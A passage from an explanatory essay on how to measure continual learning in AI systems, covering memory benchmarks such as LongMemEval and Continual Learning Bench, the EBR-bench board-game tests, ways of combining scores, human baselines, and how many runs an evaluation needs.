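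The standard history is about 115,000 tokens long. In 2024, GPT-4o answered 87.0 percent of the questions when it was given only the relevant sessions and 60.6 percent when it was given the whole history. Scores are now much higher. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6 percent for its memory system and 94.9 percent for the next best, and *EnSIMem* (2026) reports 92.8 percent for another. With 500 questions, chance can move a score near 95 percent by about two points either way, so the top two systems are effectively tied.

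Results from different papers are hard to compare. *Agent Zero Memory* tested its system with eight models, which all scored between 92.2 and 95.6 percent. It takes this as evidence that the memory system matters more than the model. But *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) tested several memory systems with two smaller or cheaper models, with reasoning turned off, and the best scored 58.0 and 65.6 percent. On LoCoMo, a similar test, the memory system mem0 scores 65.3 percent in *EnSIMem*'s comparison and 92.5 percent in *Agent Zero Memory*'s. Mem0 may have improved between the two measurements, but the models and graders may also differ.

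The standard version of LongMemEval also no longer requires long-term memory. Current models can read its 115,000-token histories all at once, and in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* a model with the entire history in its context scored 66.6 percent, slightly better than with any of the memory systems. To test memory, an evaluator has to use a history that doesn't fit in the model's context, such as the longer version with 1.5 million tokens, or prevent the system from rereading the history.

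*Beyond Recall* (2026) objects that every answer in LongMemEval is a fact that someone stated in the conversation. This is slightly overstated, since some questions require adding up or comparing facts from different sessions, but the test does not require the system to apply what it has learned to a task. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) adds a check that answers don't rely on outdated information, which a good learner should discard.

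*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests memory in a setting closer to ordinary work. The history is a set of records of an agent's past attempts at tasks on websites, such as a shop's administration pages, totaling up to 115 million tokens. The 451 questions cover what an experienced colleague would know, including how to carry out common procedures and which problems recur. Without the records, the best model tested correctly answered 14.1 percent of a subset of the questions. The best memory system, which uses a coding agent to search the records, correctly answered 74.9 percent with 100 records and 70.1 percent with about 500.

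| Kind of question | 100 records | About 500 records | Only the relevant records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed facts about the site | 82.0% | 78.8% | 98.6% |
| How pages respond to actions | 72.4% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| Procedures | 72.6% | 61.3% | 81.5% |
| Recurring problems | 48.3% | 44.9% | 51.7% |

The last column comes from a separate experiment in which a coding agent received the right records and only had to read them. That experiment used slightly different questions, so the comparison with the other two columns is approximate. The memory system did worst on recurring problems, but its score there was only a few points below that of the agent that didn't have to search. Most of its failures on these problems came from misinterpreting records rather than failing to find them. On fixed facts, where it scored highest, having to search lowered its score by more than 16 points. The scores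 for recurring problems seem to rest on just 29 questions, so chance could move them by about 18 points in either direction.

### Recalling a fact and using a skill

Even the questions about procedures ask only for a description, and a system that can describe a procedure may still fail to carry it out. *MemoryArena* (2026) tests whether agents can use what they learned in earlier sessions to act correctly in later ones. Leading memory methods had low success rates on its tasks. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) cites this result as evidence that good performance on conversational tests does not necessarily carry over to tasks that require action.

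Part of the reason is that a recall question indicates what to look for. If someone asks the assistant for the rule on disputed invoices, it can search its notes for those words. When a €900 payment arrives, nobody mentions disputes, so the assistant has to realise there is something to look up. A system can also answer a recall question by storing everything and copying out the relevant line, but no note contains the correct booking for a new payment.

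Results are similar for systems that store lessons in their weights. Fine-tuned models kept most of their ability to pick the right multiple-choice answer but became worse at producing code and mathematics. An evaluator who relies on recall or recognition is therefore likely to overestimate retention, however the system stores its lessons.

Conversely, people with severe amnesia can improve at a manual task over several days without remembering that they practised it. An assistant that learned the payment rule through changes to its weights might likewise book payments correctly but be unable to state the rule, so failing a recall question does not prove that it has lost the skill.

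A failure on a skill test may have nothing to do with memory, as with the recurring problems in *LongMemEval-V2*. To separate memory failures from others, the evaluator can give the same payments to another copy of the assistant that can read the rule. Suppose the assistant books 90 percent of new payments correctly just after the lesson and 60 percent after 500 later tasks, while a copy that has done the same tasks and can read the rule books 75 percent correctly. About 15 of the 30 lost points are then due to memory. The other 15 have a different cause, perhaps habits from the later tasks or a context full of old notes, so a better memory search would not recover them.

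## Testing whether a system improves over a sequence of tasks

An assistant at work usually does one job after another, rather than getting one lesson followed by one test, and each job may teach it something useful for the next. Snorkel AI (2026), which helped build a benchmark that uses a sequence of tasks, asks of a model that has reached its tenth problem, "did any of the first nine help?" The earlier problems can help only if the model retained something from them and can transfer it to a slightly different problem.

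### Measuring gain

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives a system a series of related problems in each of six domains. The problems in a domain have something in common that the system is unlikely to know from its training and has to discover.

| Domain | Problems | What the system could learn | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | Where an unfamiliar database keeps its data, and in what format | Some tables and columns, after question 20 |
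| Software bugs | 19 | The layout and test commands of a codebase | The codebase, after the ninth bug |
| Radio spectrum | 90 | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | More transmitters become active |
| Patient survival | 20 | What predicts survival in a fictional disease | Each study records different variables |
| Poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed strategy | The opponent, with two of the three returning later |
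| Furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates and price effects in three stores | Which store's sales the system can see |

In the database task, the system answers questions about product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score for a correct answer is the fraction of the 15 queries it did not use. A correct answer after three queries scores 1 − 3/15 = 0.8, and a wrong answer scores zero. A system that remembers what it learned from earlier queries will need fewer queries for later questions.

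Asawa and colleagues test for learning by running each system twice on the same problems, once with its earlier experience (stateful) and once starting every problem afresh (stateless). The gain is the stateful score minus the stateless score, so the difficulty of the problems affects both scores equally. The stateful score alone would not be enough to show learning, because it could rise if later problems were easier, and a strong model could score high without learning anything along the way.

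Because the domains use different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (stateful score − stateless score) ÷ (maximum score − stateless score).

If a system scores 0.55 with its history and 0.40 without it, and the maximum is 1.0, its normalised gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 0.25.

This formula magnifies score changes for systems that start with high scores. A rise from 0.80 to 0.85 also gives a normalised gain of 0.25, although the raw gain is a third as large. A fall from 0.80 to 0.65 gives −0.75, so one bad result can greatly lower an average over several domains.

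The maximum score may also be unattainable. A perfect score on the database task requires answering every question without exploratory queries, including the first question about a database the system has never seen. Even an ideal learner would score lower than that, so a normalised gain of 25 percent is more than a quarter of the achievable gain.

Any comparison with a fresh copy also needs an irrelevant-experience control. Here, that could be a third run in which the system first works through problems from one of the other five domains.

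### What the systems gained

The table shows the average normalised gain over the six domains, in percent. With full context, the model's input includes the entire history of the run. With a notepad, the model keeps its own notes and rereads them at each step. The coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, summarise the history when it gets too long.

| Model | Full context | Notepad | mem0 | ACE | Coding agent |
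|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 18.2 | – | – | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 7.8 | 20.2 | 8.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.4 | – | – | – |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full context gained the most, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. ACE's results support this, since it gained less than half as much as full context with the same model and cost more than three times as much to run. But mem0 tied with full context on GPT-5.4 at the same cost, and the notepad did slightly better than full context on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The margins of error are also wide, at ±3.6 points for the leading system and ±9.1 for GPT-5.4 with full context.

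Full context has an advantage in this benchmark because the sequences are short. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments may last much longer, and a year of invoices would not fit in any current model's context. A new session also starts with an empty context, so the best score in the table does not show that the system would remember anything the next day.

The averages don't show the large differences between domains. One can calculate the normalised gain in each domain from the total scores the paper gives for each system.

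| Domain | Sonnet 4.6, full context | Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | GPT-5.4, mem0 | GPT-5.4, full context | GPT-5.4, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales | 71% | 65% | 42% | 57% | 13% |
| Database questions | 25% | 44% | 36% | 24% | 7% |
| Radio spectrum | 24% | 35% | 20% | 38% | 0% |
| Software bugs | 23% | 6% | 27% | 7% | 18% |
| Patient survival | 7% | −13% | −3% | −2% | 13% |
| Poker | 3% | 7% | −2% | −4% | 0% |

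Nearly half of the leading system's average comes from furniture sales. Without that domain, Sonnet 4.6 averages 16.3 percent with full context and 15.6 percent with Claude Code, while GPT-5.4 averages 15.8 percent with mem0 and 12.7 percent with full context. Across the other five domains, then, full context has little if any advantage over a good memory system.

The stateful system may gain easily on the sales task because it can keep the files from earlier years, while the stateless system sees only one store's sales for one year. So the stateful system has more data to work with, even if it drew no conclusions from those files at the time. Similarly, a system can do well on the spectrum task by keeping a list of every transmitter it has seen.

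Patient survival and poker require the system to infer something that no single observation reveals. Seven of the 12 systems did worse on patient survival with their history than without it, and five did worse at poker. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds in the stateless poker run but 115 with its notepad (a big blind is the larger of poker's two compulsory bets). The systems seem better at keeping observations than at working out rules from them, though the survival task is also harder to learn because the system never finds out how accurate its estimates were.

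An evaluator could test this explanation by giving the stateless system all the old sales files. If that system then did as well as the stateful system, the gain would have come from having the data. Any remaining gain would have to come from something the stateful system worked out earlier, such as a growth rate or a reusable program.

The stateless baselines are less reliable than the stateful scores. Asawa and colleagues averaged five stateful runs for nearly every system but measured each baseline only once, because the order of the problems cannot affect it. The baseline can still vary by chance. GPT-5.4's stateless total on patient survival ranged from 0.38 to 1.38 across five harnesses, out of a possible 3.24, though some of that range may reflect real differences between the harnesses. The notepad had the highest baseline and a normalised gain of −48 percent in that domain, which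 lowered its average gain from 19.0 to 7.8 percent. The published margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the baseline, so an evaluator should repeat the stateless runs as often as the stateful ones.

The newest leaderboard, on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, covers the same 12 systems but gives different averages. Sonnet 4.6 gains 24.1 percent with either full context or Claude Code. GPT-5.4 gains 22.4 percent with mem0, 18.9 percent with full context, and 15.6 percent with the notepad, twice the notepad's figure in the paper. Snorkel AI does not explain the differences. The leaderboard has no scores for models released since April 2026, so it can't show whether they learn better.

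### When an old lesson becomes wrong

In the database task, a migration after question 20 adds a column of updated prices to the electronics table but leaves the old column in place. A query that gave the right answer to question 20 will still run on question 21, but it will return an outdated price with no error message. To avoid this mistake, the system has to detect the new column or check its notes against the data. Asawa and colleagues found that leading systems often kept relying on incorrect conclusions they had reached early, even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

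A system should respond differently to a change of domain than to a change in the facts. When the bug-fixing work moves to a second codebase, what the system learned about the first is irrelevant for now but still true, and it would be useful again if the work moved back. After the migration, the old facts about prices are wrong and the system should replace them. In the spectrum task, the channels stay the same but more transmitters become active, so the system should keep its old list and add to it. A system that always keeps its old information would do well with the transmitters and badly with the prices, so evaluators should report results for each kind of change separately.

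Evaluators also need to report scores from just after a change separately. Suppose the accounting assistant handles 40 payments, and after the first 20 the company decides to start paying disputed invoices.

| Payments | Correct with history | Correct without history | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20, old rule | 14 (70%) | 8 (40%) | +30 points |
| 21–25, just after the change | 1 (20%) | 2 (40%) | −20 points |
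| 26–40, new rule | 9 (60%) | 6 (40%) | +20 points |
| All 40 | 24 (60%) | 16 (40%) | +20 points |

The overall normalised gain is 20 ÷ 60, or 33 percent, which would be higher than that of any system in the benchmark. But the assistant's experience made it perform worse than a newcomer for five payments, and a company would want to know how long that disadvantage lasts.

Asawa and colleagues express the normalised gain as the sum of two parts, stability and plasticity. Stability comes from the first problem after each change, when the system has only its earlier experience to use. Plasticity comes from all the other problems, on which the system has had some feedback under the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest stability, while full context and Claude Code got most of their gain from plasticity. ACE and full context with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability.

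The split between stability and plasticity can mislead because each part is weighted by its number of problems. The database task has only two stability questions, 1 and 21, and the system hasn't learned anything before question 1. Suppose the gain is 0 on question 1, 0.30 on question 21 and 0.35 on average for the other 38, with a stateless score of 0.20 throughout. The stability part is then 2/40 × 0.15 ÷ 0.80, or 1 percent, and the plasticity part is 38/40 × 0.35 ÷ 0.80, or 42 percent. Stability looks negligible, although the gain on question 21 was almost as large as the average gain on the other 38. An evaluator should report the average gain per problem for each part and leave out the first problem.

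A system can also have low stability either because it has forgotten everything, and so gains nothing on question 21, or because it remembers the old prices perfectly, which may make it do even worse. The poker task can distinguish between these causes because two of the opponents come back. If a system plays well against a returning opponent from the first hand, it has retained what it learned about that opponent despite playing others in between.

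Some systems overreacted to new feedback. In the sales task, one agent concluded after a single round of feedback that it had forecast too many sales of a king bed frame in New York. It gave that feedback more weight than all the growth it had previously seen for the product, and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. Its overall score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936. It then predicted 321 sales for the following year, with growth of about 16 percent a year after that.

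In the survival task, an agent with a notepad failed to use what it knew. It had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, but 28 of them were defined by variables that appeared in earlier studies and not in the current one. The agent dismissed those 28 groups as belonging to a different study and submitted the same three numbers for each. It scored 0.005 out of a possible 0.162 or so. Asawa and colleagues call this a failure of plasticity, but one could equally call it a failure to apply old knowledge, which is closer to a failure of transfer.

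### How the tasks in a sequence are related

Gain depends on how much of what a system learns from earlier tasks applies to later ones. If the tasks have nothing in common, even a perfect learner will gain nothing. AgentCL, a benchmark from June 2026, addresses this by controlling how the tasks in a stream relate to one another. With such control, an evaluator can give the assistant one stream in which every job uses the "oldest first" rule and another in which the jobs share only the software. If the gains are equal, they probably come from practice with the software.

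Sequences of real work offer less control. *SWE-Bench-CL* (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025) arranges 273 software issues into eight sequences, one for each codebase. Only 100 of the issues share files with another issue in their sequence. In the sequence for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, only four of the 32 issues do. The correct solutions also have little text in common, with an average overlap of 0.11, where 1 means the same set of words and symbols. A small gain on these sequences could therefore mean that the system learns poorly or that there was little to carry over from one issue to the next.

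The order of the tasks also matters. *SWE-Bench-CL* puts easier issues first within each codebase, so a system's success rate could fall even while it is learning. The stateless comparison corrects for this if both runs attempt the same issues. Running the sequence in several orders, as Asawa and colleagues do within each stage of most of their tasks, would also help, because one unusually informative early task can raise the gain on all later tasks.

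To sum up a system's performance, Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal propose a score called CL-F*β*, which combines stability with plasticity. An F-score is a weighted harmonic mean, in which *β* determines the balance between the two parts. With equal weights, a plasticity of 0.9 and a stability of 0.3 give

2 × 0.9 × 0.3 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.45,

compared with an ordinary average of 0.60. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a system cannot make up for severe forgetting by learning quickly. But a system that learns little and forgets little, with the two figures reversed, would also score 0.45, so the score is only informative alongside its parts.

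The first results from *SWE-Bench-CL* were inconclusive. The models solved fewer than about 8.5 percent of the issues, and memory made no difference or slightly lowered their scores. The researchers blame evaluation software designed for an earlier version of the dataset, which caused many attempts to fail and filled the memory with records of failures. A memory test needs a reasonable initial success rate, or the system has few good examples to learn from.

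Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal also put an unrelated issue and its solution before a new issue in the prompt, and found that the models' answers changed considerably. They take this as a warning about memory systems that retrieve the wrong material. But they measured how much the answers changed, not whether they got worse, and they did not rerun the original prompt to see how much the answers vary without the unrelated material.

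### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests learning with EBR-bench, a benchmark in which models repeatedly play the board game Earthborne Rangers. The player explores a wilderness and tries to complete up to 21 objectives. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the tested part once. The game is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised it. Models can keep notes, and only the last few playthroughs count towards the score.

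In the first results, reported in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert player's score of 20.

The models repeated the same mistakes. Enemies and obstacles in the game cause "fatigue," which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, and random play takes about 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1, which gave them about half as many rounds per day as the expert. They also tried few kinds of deck, although they could have used most of the playthroughs to experiment. The best deck may allow twice the score of the worst.

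Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide written by an experienced player. With it, they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives, and a later, more specific guide helped them more. Part of the problem was therefore that the models' own notes were less useful than they could have been. Adding a guide is useful in any test of this kind because it helps show whether a model failed to discover a lesson or failed to apply it.

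Later in July, Epoch AI introduced a measure much like gain, called the learning score. It is a model's result after ten playthroughs minus its result in a separate run of two, in which the model is told to do as well as possible immediately. The result of each run is the better of its last two playthroughs. If a model completes 9 and 12 objectives at the end of the long run and 8 and 10 in the short run, its learning score is 12 − 10 = 2. Subtracting the short run's average of 9 instead would give 3, but this would overstate learning, because the better of two results is usually higher than their average even when the model has learned nothing.

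In September, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than any earlier model. An update on 7 October, listed on Epoch AI's researcher page *Benjamin Ou*, reported perfect scores in more than half of Astra's attempts. Astra had found a way to use one overpowered card to avoid much of the game's difficulty, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. The best human player in Epoch AI's study used the same card. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page calls this approach legitimate, but Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure broader learning than the discovery of "one weird trick."

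A perfect score obtained this way does not by itself show that Astra learned from practice. Astra could have worked out the trick by reading the card before its first game, in which case playing more games didn't help. Or it could have discovered the trick in the third game, written it down and used it from then on, which would be real learning and retention, though of a single fact. Both would produce the same final score, but comparing the ten-playthrough run with the two-playthrough run would help distinguish them, as would checking when the trick first appears in the notes.

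Even if Astra did learn the trick through practice, that would show little about transfer, because the trick depends on one card. An evaluator could turn the ban into a test by letting a model practise with the card and then removing it halfway through. A model that had learned to manage fatigue and plan its route would keep most of its score, while one that had learned only the trick would fall to a beginner's level. The same check works outside games: if the accounting assistant's score jumps suddenly, the evaluator should look for a shortcut, such as a field in the software that reveals the answer, then remove it and test again.

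Newer models do improve with practice. In October, Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and that other leading models completed two or three more. Benjamin Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, later identified Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The July result is therefore out of date, and the lack of learning it reported seems to have been due more to the models of the time than to a permanent limit of note-taking.

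The comparison with people in Ou's title is less exact than it sounds. Epoch AI could not make people forget the game and start again with only two playthroughs, so it calculated their learning scores by comparing their last two playthroughs with their first two. The players knew that the early playthroughs wouldn't count, so they may have used them to explore. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could inflate the human scores, although it reviewed the games and found that people made an earnest effort from the start.

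EBR-bench scores also depend on the harness. Changing how full the context gets before the harness summarises it moved some models' scores by one to three objectives, about as much as most leading models gained from practice in October. GPT-5.5 did better with earlier summaries and Claude Fable 5 with later ones. Long and short runs should therefore use the same setting, and a model that seems not to learn should be retested with a different one.

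Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI in July, thought the setup made it harder for models to show what they could learn. The auditors found that models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them, and suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability under test. That choice is reasonable for measuring how a product behaves without help, but an evaluator who wants to find out the most a model can learn would do better to follow the auditors' advice.

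### Improvement within a single task

A system can also improve while working on one long task. *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 such tasks, and the system works on each for at least 12 hours. People would need an average of about 57 hours per task. The system gets feedback as it works and can use it to improve its solution.

ByteDance's Seed research group, which created the benchmark, reports in its *EdgeBench* article that average performance over time fits a smooth curve very closely (*R*² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit). It also reports that the speed of learning has doubled about every three months across generations of leading models.

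These results are evidence that systems make increasingly good use of feedback, but they show neither transfer nor lasting retention. The system works on the same problem throughout, so there is no second domain in which to measure transfer. The test also ends with the task, so it does not show whether the system could still use what it learned in a new session the next day.

A system's best result on a task can improve without any learning. Suppose a system makes independent attempts at a problem, each with a 10 percent chance of success, and keeps the best one. The chance that it has solved the problem is 10 percent after one attempt, 65 percent after ten and 90 percent after 22, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. Averaged over many tasks, this would also produce a smooth rising curve. To distinguish learning from repeated guessing, an evaluator can track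 the success rate of new attempts as well as the best result so far, or compare the system with copies that make the same number of attempts without seeing the feedback.

A test like this could measure both transfer and retention if it had one more stage. After the 12 hours, the evaluator starts a new session, lets the system keep only what it would normally keep, and gives it a different task that needs some of the same methods. A fresh copy of the system attempts the second task for comparison. Qin and colleagues did something similar with shorter research tasks and found that earlier experience mostly helped agents reach their first solution sooner.

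### Systems that learn after release

Epoch AI points out that a system able to learn on the job would be harder to assess for dangerous capabilities before release, because it could acquire them afterwards. Testing a fresh copy amounts to a stateless run, so it can miss what the system will be able to do after a month of practice.

The more a system improves with practice, the more a short test underestimates it. In July, an assessment of GPT-5.5 based on two playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers would have given much the same result as one based on 30. By October, a two-playthrough assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 would have missed five of the objectives that the model could complete after practice. A model that improves this much at finding flaws in software could pass a safety test and fail the same test a few days later.

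An evaluator can reduce the risk by testing the system both before and after practice. The practice should use the memory that the released product will have, include feedback, and continue until the score stops rising or the budget runs out. If the score is still rising when practice ends, the evaluator should report the last score as a lower limit on what the system could do. The practice covers only the lessons the evaluator thought to include, and users will teach the system others. If the system keeps what it learns, the developer therefore also needs to repeat the tests after release, on copies that have the memories the system has built up in use.

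## Combining the scores and comparing them with people

Most readers will want a single verdict from an evaluator's measurements of transfer, retention and gain, but that verdict depends heavily on how the evaluator combines them. For example, the scorecard of Hendrycks and colleagues weights ten abilities equally, so a system that cannot store new memories but is perfect at the other nine abilities still scores 90 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a total could mislead and recommend publishing all ten scores.

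### Weights and averages

Reynolds objects to equal weights partly because of this memory problem, but Reynolds's own weights give storage only 7 percent, compared with 14 percent for reasoning. These weights depend mainly on how closely each ability tracks the general factor in people, and they raise the forgetful system's score to 93 percent. Reynolds suggests publishing both totals and treating a gap of less than five points as a sign that equal weights did no harm. The gap here is three points, so a reader who followed that rule would miss a complete failure of memory.

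The type of average matters more than the weights. A geometric mean multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root, so one very low score pulls the result down sharply. The table shows the results of several methods for the forgetful system and for the published scores of GPT-5, which also got zero for storage.

| Method | Forgetful system | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 90% | 57% |
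| Reynolds's weights | 93% | 64% |
| Geometric mean, with zeros raised to 1% | 63% | 39% |
| Geometric mean, with zeros raised to 0.0001% | 25% | 15% |
| Geometric mean, with zeros left alone | 0% | 0% |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* uses the tiny floor in the fourth row to keep a single zero from reducing the combined score to zero. The floor is arbitrary, but it largely determines the result. Raising GPT-5's storage score from zero to 30 percent would add three points to the equal-weight total but would raise the geometric mean in the fourth row from 15 to 54 percent. More than half of that rise would come from the first percentage point of storage, a difference few tests could reliably detect.

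The paper's preferred score averages over a range of means, from the ordinary average to the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more than they do the geometric mean. By this measure GPT-4 scores 7 percent and GPT-5 scores 24 percent. The paper argues that 24 percent is more credible than GPT-5's ordinary average, partly because GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 percent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support because the two scores are on unrelated scales.

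### When one weakness should count heavily

Reynolds also uses a geometric mean to combine the three indices of stability described earlier, because it has low substitutability, meaning that strength in one part can make up for only some of the weakness in another. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.67 and a geometric mean of about 0.54.

Low substitutability makes sense when every part has to work for the job to succeed. To fill a warehouse order using its March lesson, the accounting assistant must have learned the rule, still have it in June, and notice that it applies. If these steps succeed 90, 90 and 20 percent of the time, each given that the earlier ones did, the assistant completes all three about 16 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2). The geometric mean is the cube root of that product, so it ranks systems by how often they complete all three steps, which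 an ordinary average may not do.

The geometric mean makes less sense when one part can replace another, like the saved notes and past conversations that both contained the payment rule. It is also hard to defend across all ten abilities on the scorecard. A deaf adult might score zero for auditory processing, which would make their geometric mean zero, but that would not show that they lack general intelligence.

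A geometric mean also needs a scale on which zero means "none." As an earlier example showed, the durable learning index can give 0.44 to a system that forgot everything. Combining that with two component scores of 0.9 gives a respectable-looking 0.71. Transfer scores can also be negative, and a geometric mean does not work with negative numbers.

Evaluators should report a profile of separate scores instead of a single number when reasonable ways of combining the scores rank the systems differently. Suppose one assistant scores 90, 90 and 20 for learning, transfer and retention, and another scores 60 on all three. The first has the higher ordinary average, 67 to 60, but the lower geometric mean, 55 to 60. A company that can reteach its assistant every week might want the first, while one that can teach it only once might want the second. If a decision requires one number, the evaluator should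 choose the formula before seeing any scores.

Another option is to set a minimum score for each part. Reynolds sketches a scheme in which a system must pass thresholds for both ability and stability to count as general-purpose. This is a suitable way to judge generality, but Reynolds also uses joint thresholds to decide which systems need a safety review. A very capable system with a poor memory would not be reviewed, although it might do a lot of harm in one session.

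### Building a human baseline

Burnell and colleagues would express each of a system's scores as a percentile of a representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education. The adults would do the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. A system that beats 70 of 100 people is at the 70th percentile. A percentile is easier to interpret than a raw score, since 60 percent correct could be poor on one test and exceptional on another.

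Sample size limits what the evaluator can claim. If a system beats all 24 people in a random sample, the evaluator can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it beats at least about 88 percent of the population. To support a claim of 99 percent, the system would have to beat everyone in a random sample of about 300.

Testing retention makes a human baseline much more expensive. Suppose 100 people must complete a lesson and a test, then return after a week, a month and three months. If a tenth of them drop out before each return visit, the study has to start with about 137 people. If the first session takes three hours and each return visit takes one, the study needs about 750 hours of paid time, or €15,000 at €20 an hour. The people who stay may have better memories or more interest in the subject than those who leave. The evaluator also can't control what participants learn between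 visits, or easily stop them from taking notes.

Measuring transfer requires even more people, because the accounting lesson, an irrelevant lesson and no lesson each need a separate group. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the evaluator needs about 100 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an eight-point effect. Comparing the groups gives only an average effect, because no individual took the test both with and without the lesson. The evaluator therefore cannot give a system's transfer a percentile, and can only compare the size of its effect with the size of the effect in people.

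Current human baselines are much less thorough than this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited reports on 101 benchmarks for models that work with images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those gave a time limit. *RAIL* (2026), a hearing benchmark based on CHC, recruited 24 people, who each answered 100 of its 640 questions. Each question got two to five answers, and nobody took the whole test, so there are no full human scores to rank a system against. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build AI agents, had two people attempt each task. They could use Claude Opus 4.8, so the comparison is with people assisted by AI.

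Better baselines exist for tests that take one sitting. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes ARC Prize's largest study of the general public, which covered the benchmark's 135 unfamiliar games. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) collected about ten answers to each of 270 questions from a pool of 117 people, who used a slider from 0 to 100 to show how sure they were. It recommends comparing models with the whole spread of human answers. This is useful for questions on which people reasonably disagree, such as moral ones, but matters less for invoice tasks, which have a correct answer.

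### How many runs are enough

Suppose five copies of the assistant learn accounting, five learn route planning, and the accounting copies then score 11 points higher in the warehouse. If scores vary between copies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the difference is

10 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 6.3 points.

With so few runs, the 95 percent confidence interval extends from about −4 to 26 points, so the experiment has not established any advantage. Even if the true advantage is 11 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. For an 80 percent chance, the number of runs needed in each arm is about

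2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² = 2 × 7.84 × (10/11)² ≈ 13,

or 14 after a correction for small samples. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 to the 80 percent chance. Detecting half the difference takes four times as many runs.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) gives a real example from reinforcement learning, in which a difference between two algorithms was significant with ten runs each but not with five. But the evaluator has to fix the number of runs beforehand. Someone who does five runs, checks the result, and adds five more only if it isn't significant will find a nonexistent effect about 8 percent of the time instead of 5.

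A pilot experiment can supply the standard deviation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at software tasks and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Transfer and retention scores probably vary more, because those agents had no lesson to learn first, and copies can learn different things from the same lesson.

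Adding test questions cannot make up for having too few runs. If each of the five accounting copies fills 400 orders and gets about half of them right, treating the 2,000 results as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 points for the group. The correct figure is 10 ÷ √5 = 4.5 points, because all 400 answers from one copy depend on how well that copy learned. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar problem in a reading test that asked many questions about each passage. The correct standard error there was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

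Pairing reduces the number of runs needed. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, since both tend to do badly on the same questions. For a transfer test, the evaluator can also pair the copies by giving one from each arm the same warehouse orders and corrections in the same sequence. If the scores within pairs have a correlation of 0.5, about nine pairs (18 runs instead of 28) are enough to detect the 11-point difference.

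Many tests are cheap enough to run this many times. Asawa and colleagues report that a full run of the leading system through all six domains of Continual Learning Bench cost about $30, so 28 runs would cost about $850. They ran each system five times, which is enough to separate the best system from the worst but not from the next three. The leader's gain is 1.5 points higher than the second system's, with a margin of error of about 6.7 points.

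### Task order, multiple tests and model updates

Task order can favour one arm by chance, so both arms should get the same set of orders. With three tasks, using all six possible orders is better than using only payments–tax–payroll, tax–payroll–payments and payroll–payments–tax. Those three put each task once in each position, but tax comes straight after payments in two of them. If a rule changes partway through, the evaluator should shuffle the tasks that come before the change separately from those that come after it.

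An evaluator who tests six target domains at three delays makes 18 comparisons. If the lesson has no effect and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60 percent. The simplest remedy is to name one main comparison in advance. Holm's method, which corrects for all 18 comparisons, sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 18 = 0.0028, the next below 0.05 ÷ 17, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026), a software library, applies such corrections to every comparison.

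When one copy takes several tests, the evaluator should save it after the lesson and restore it before each test, so that it can't learn from one test and do better on the next.

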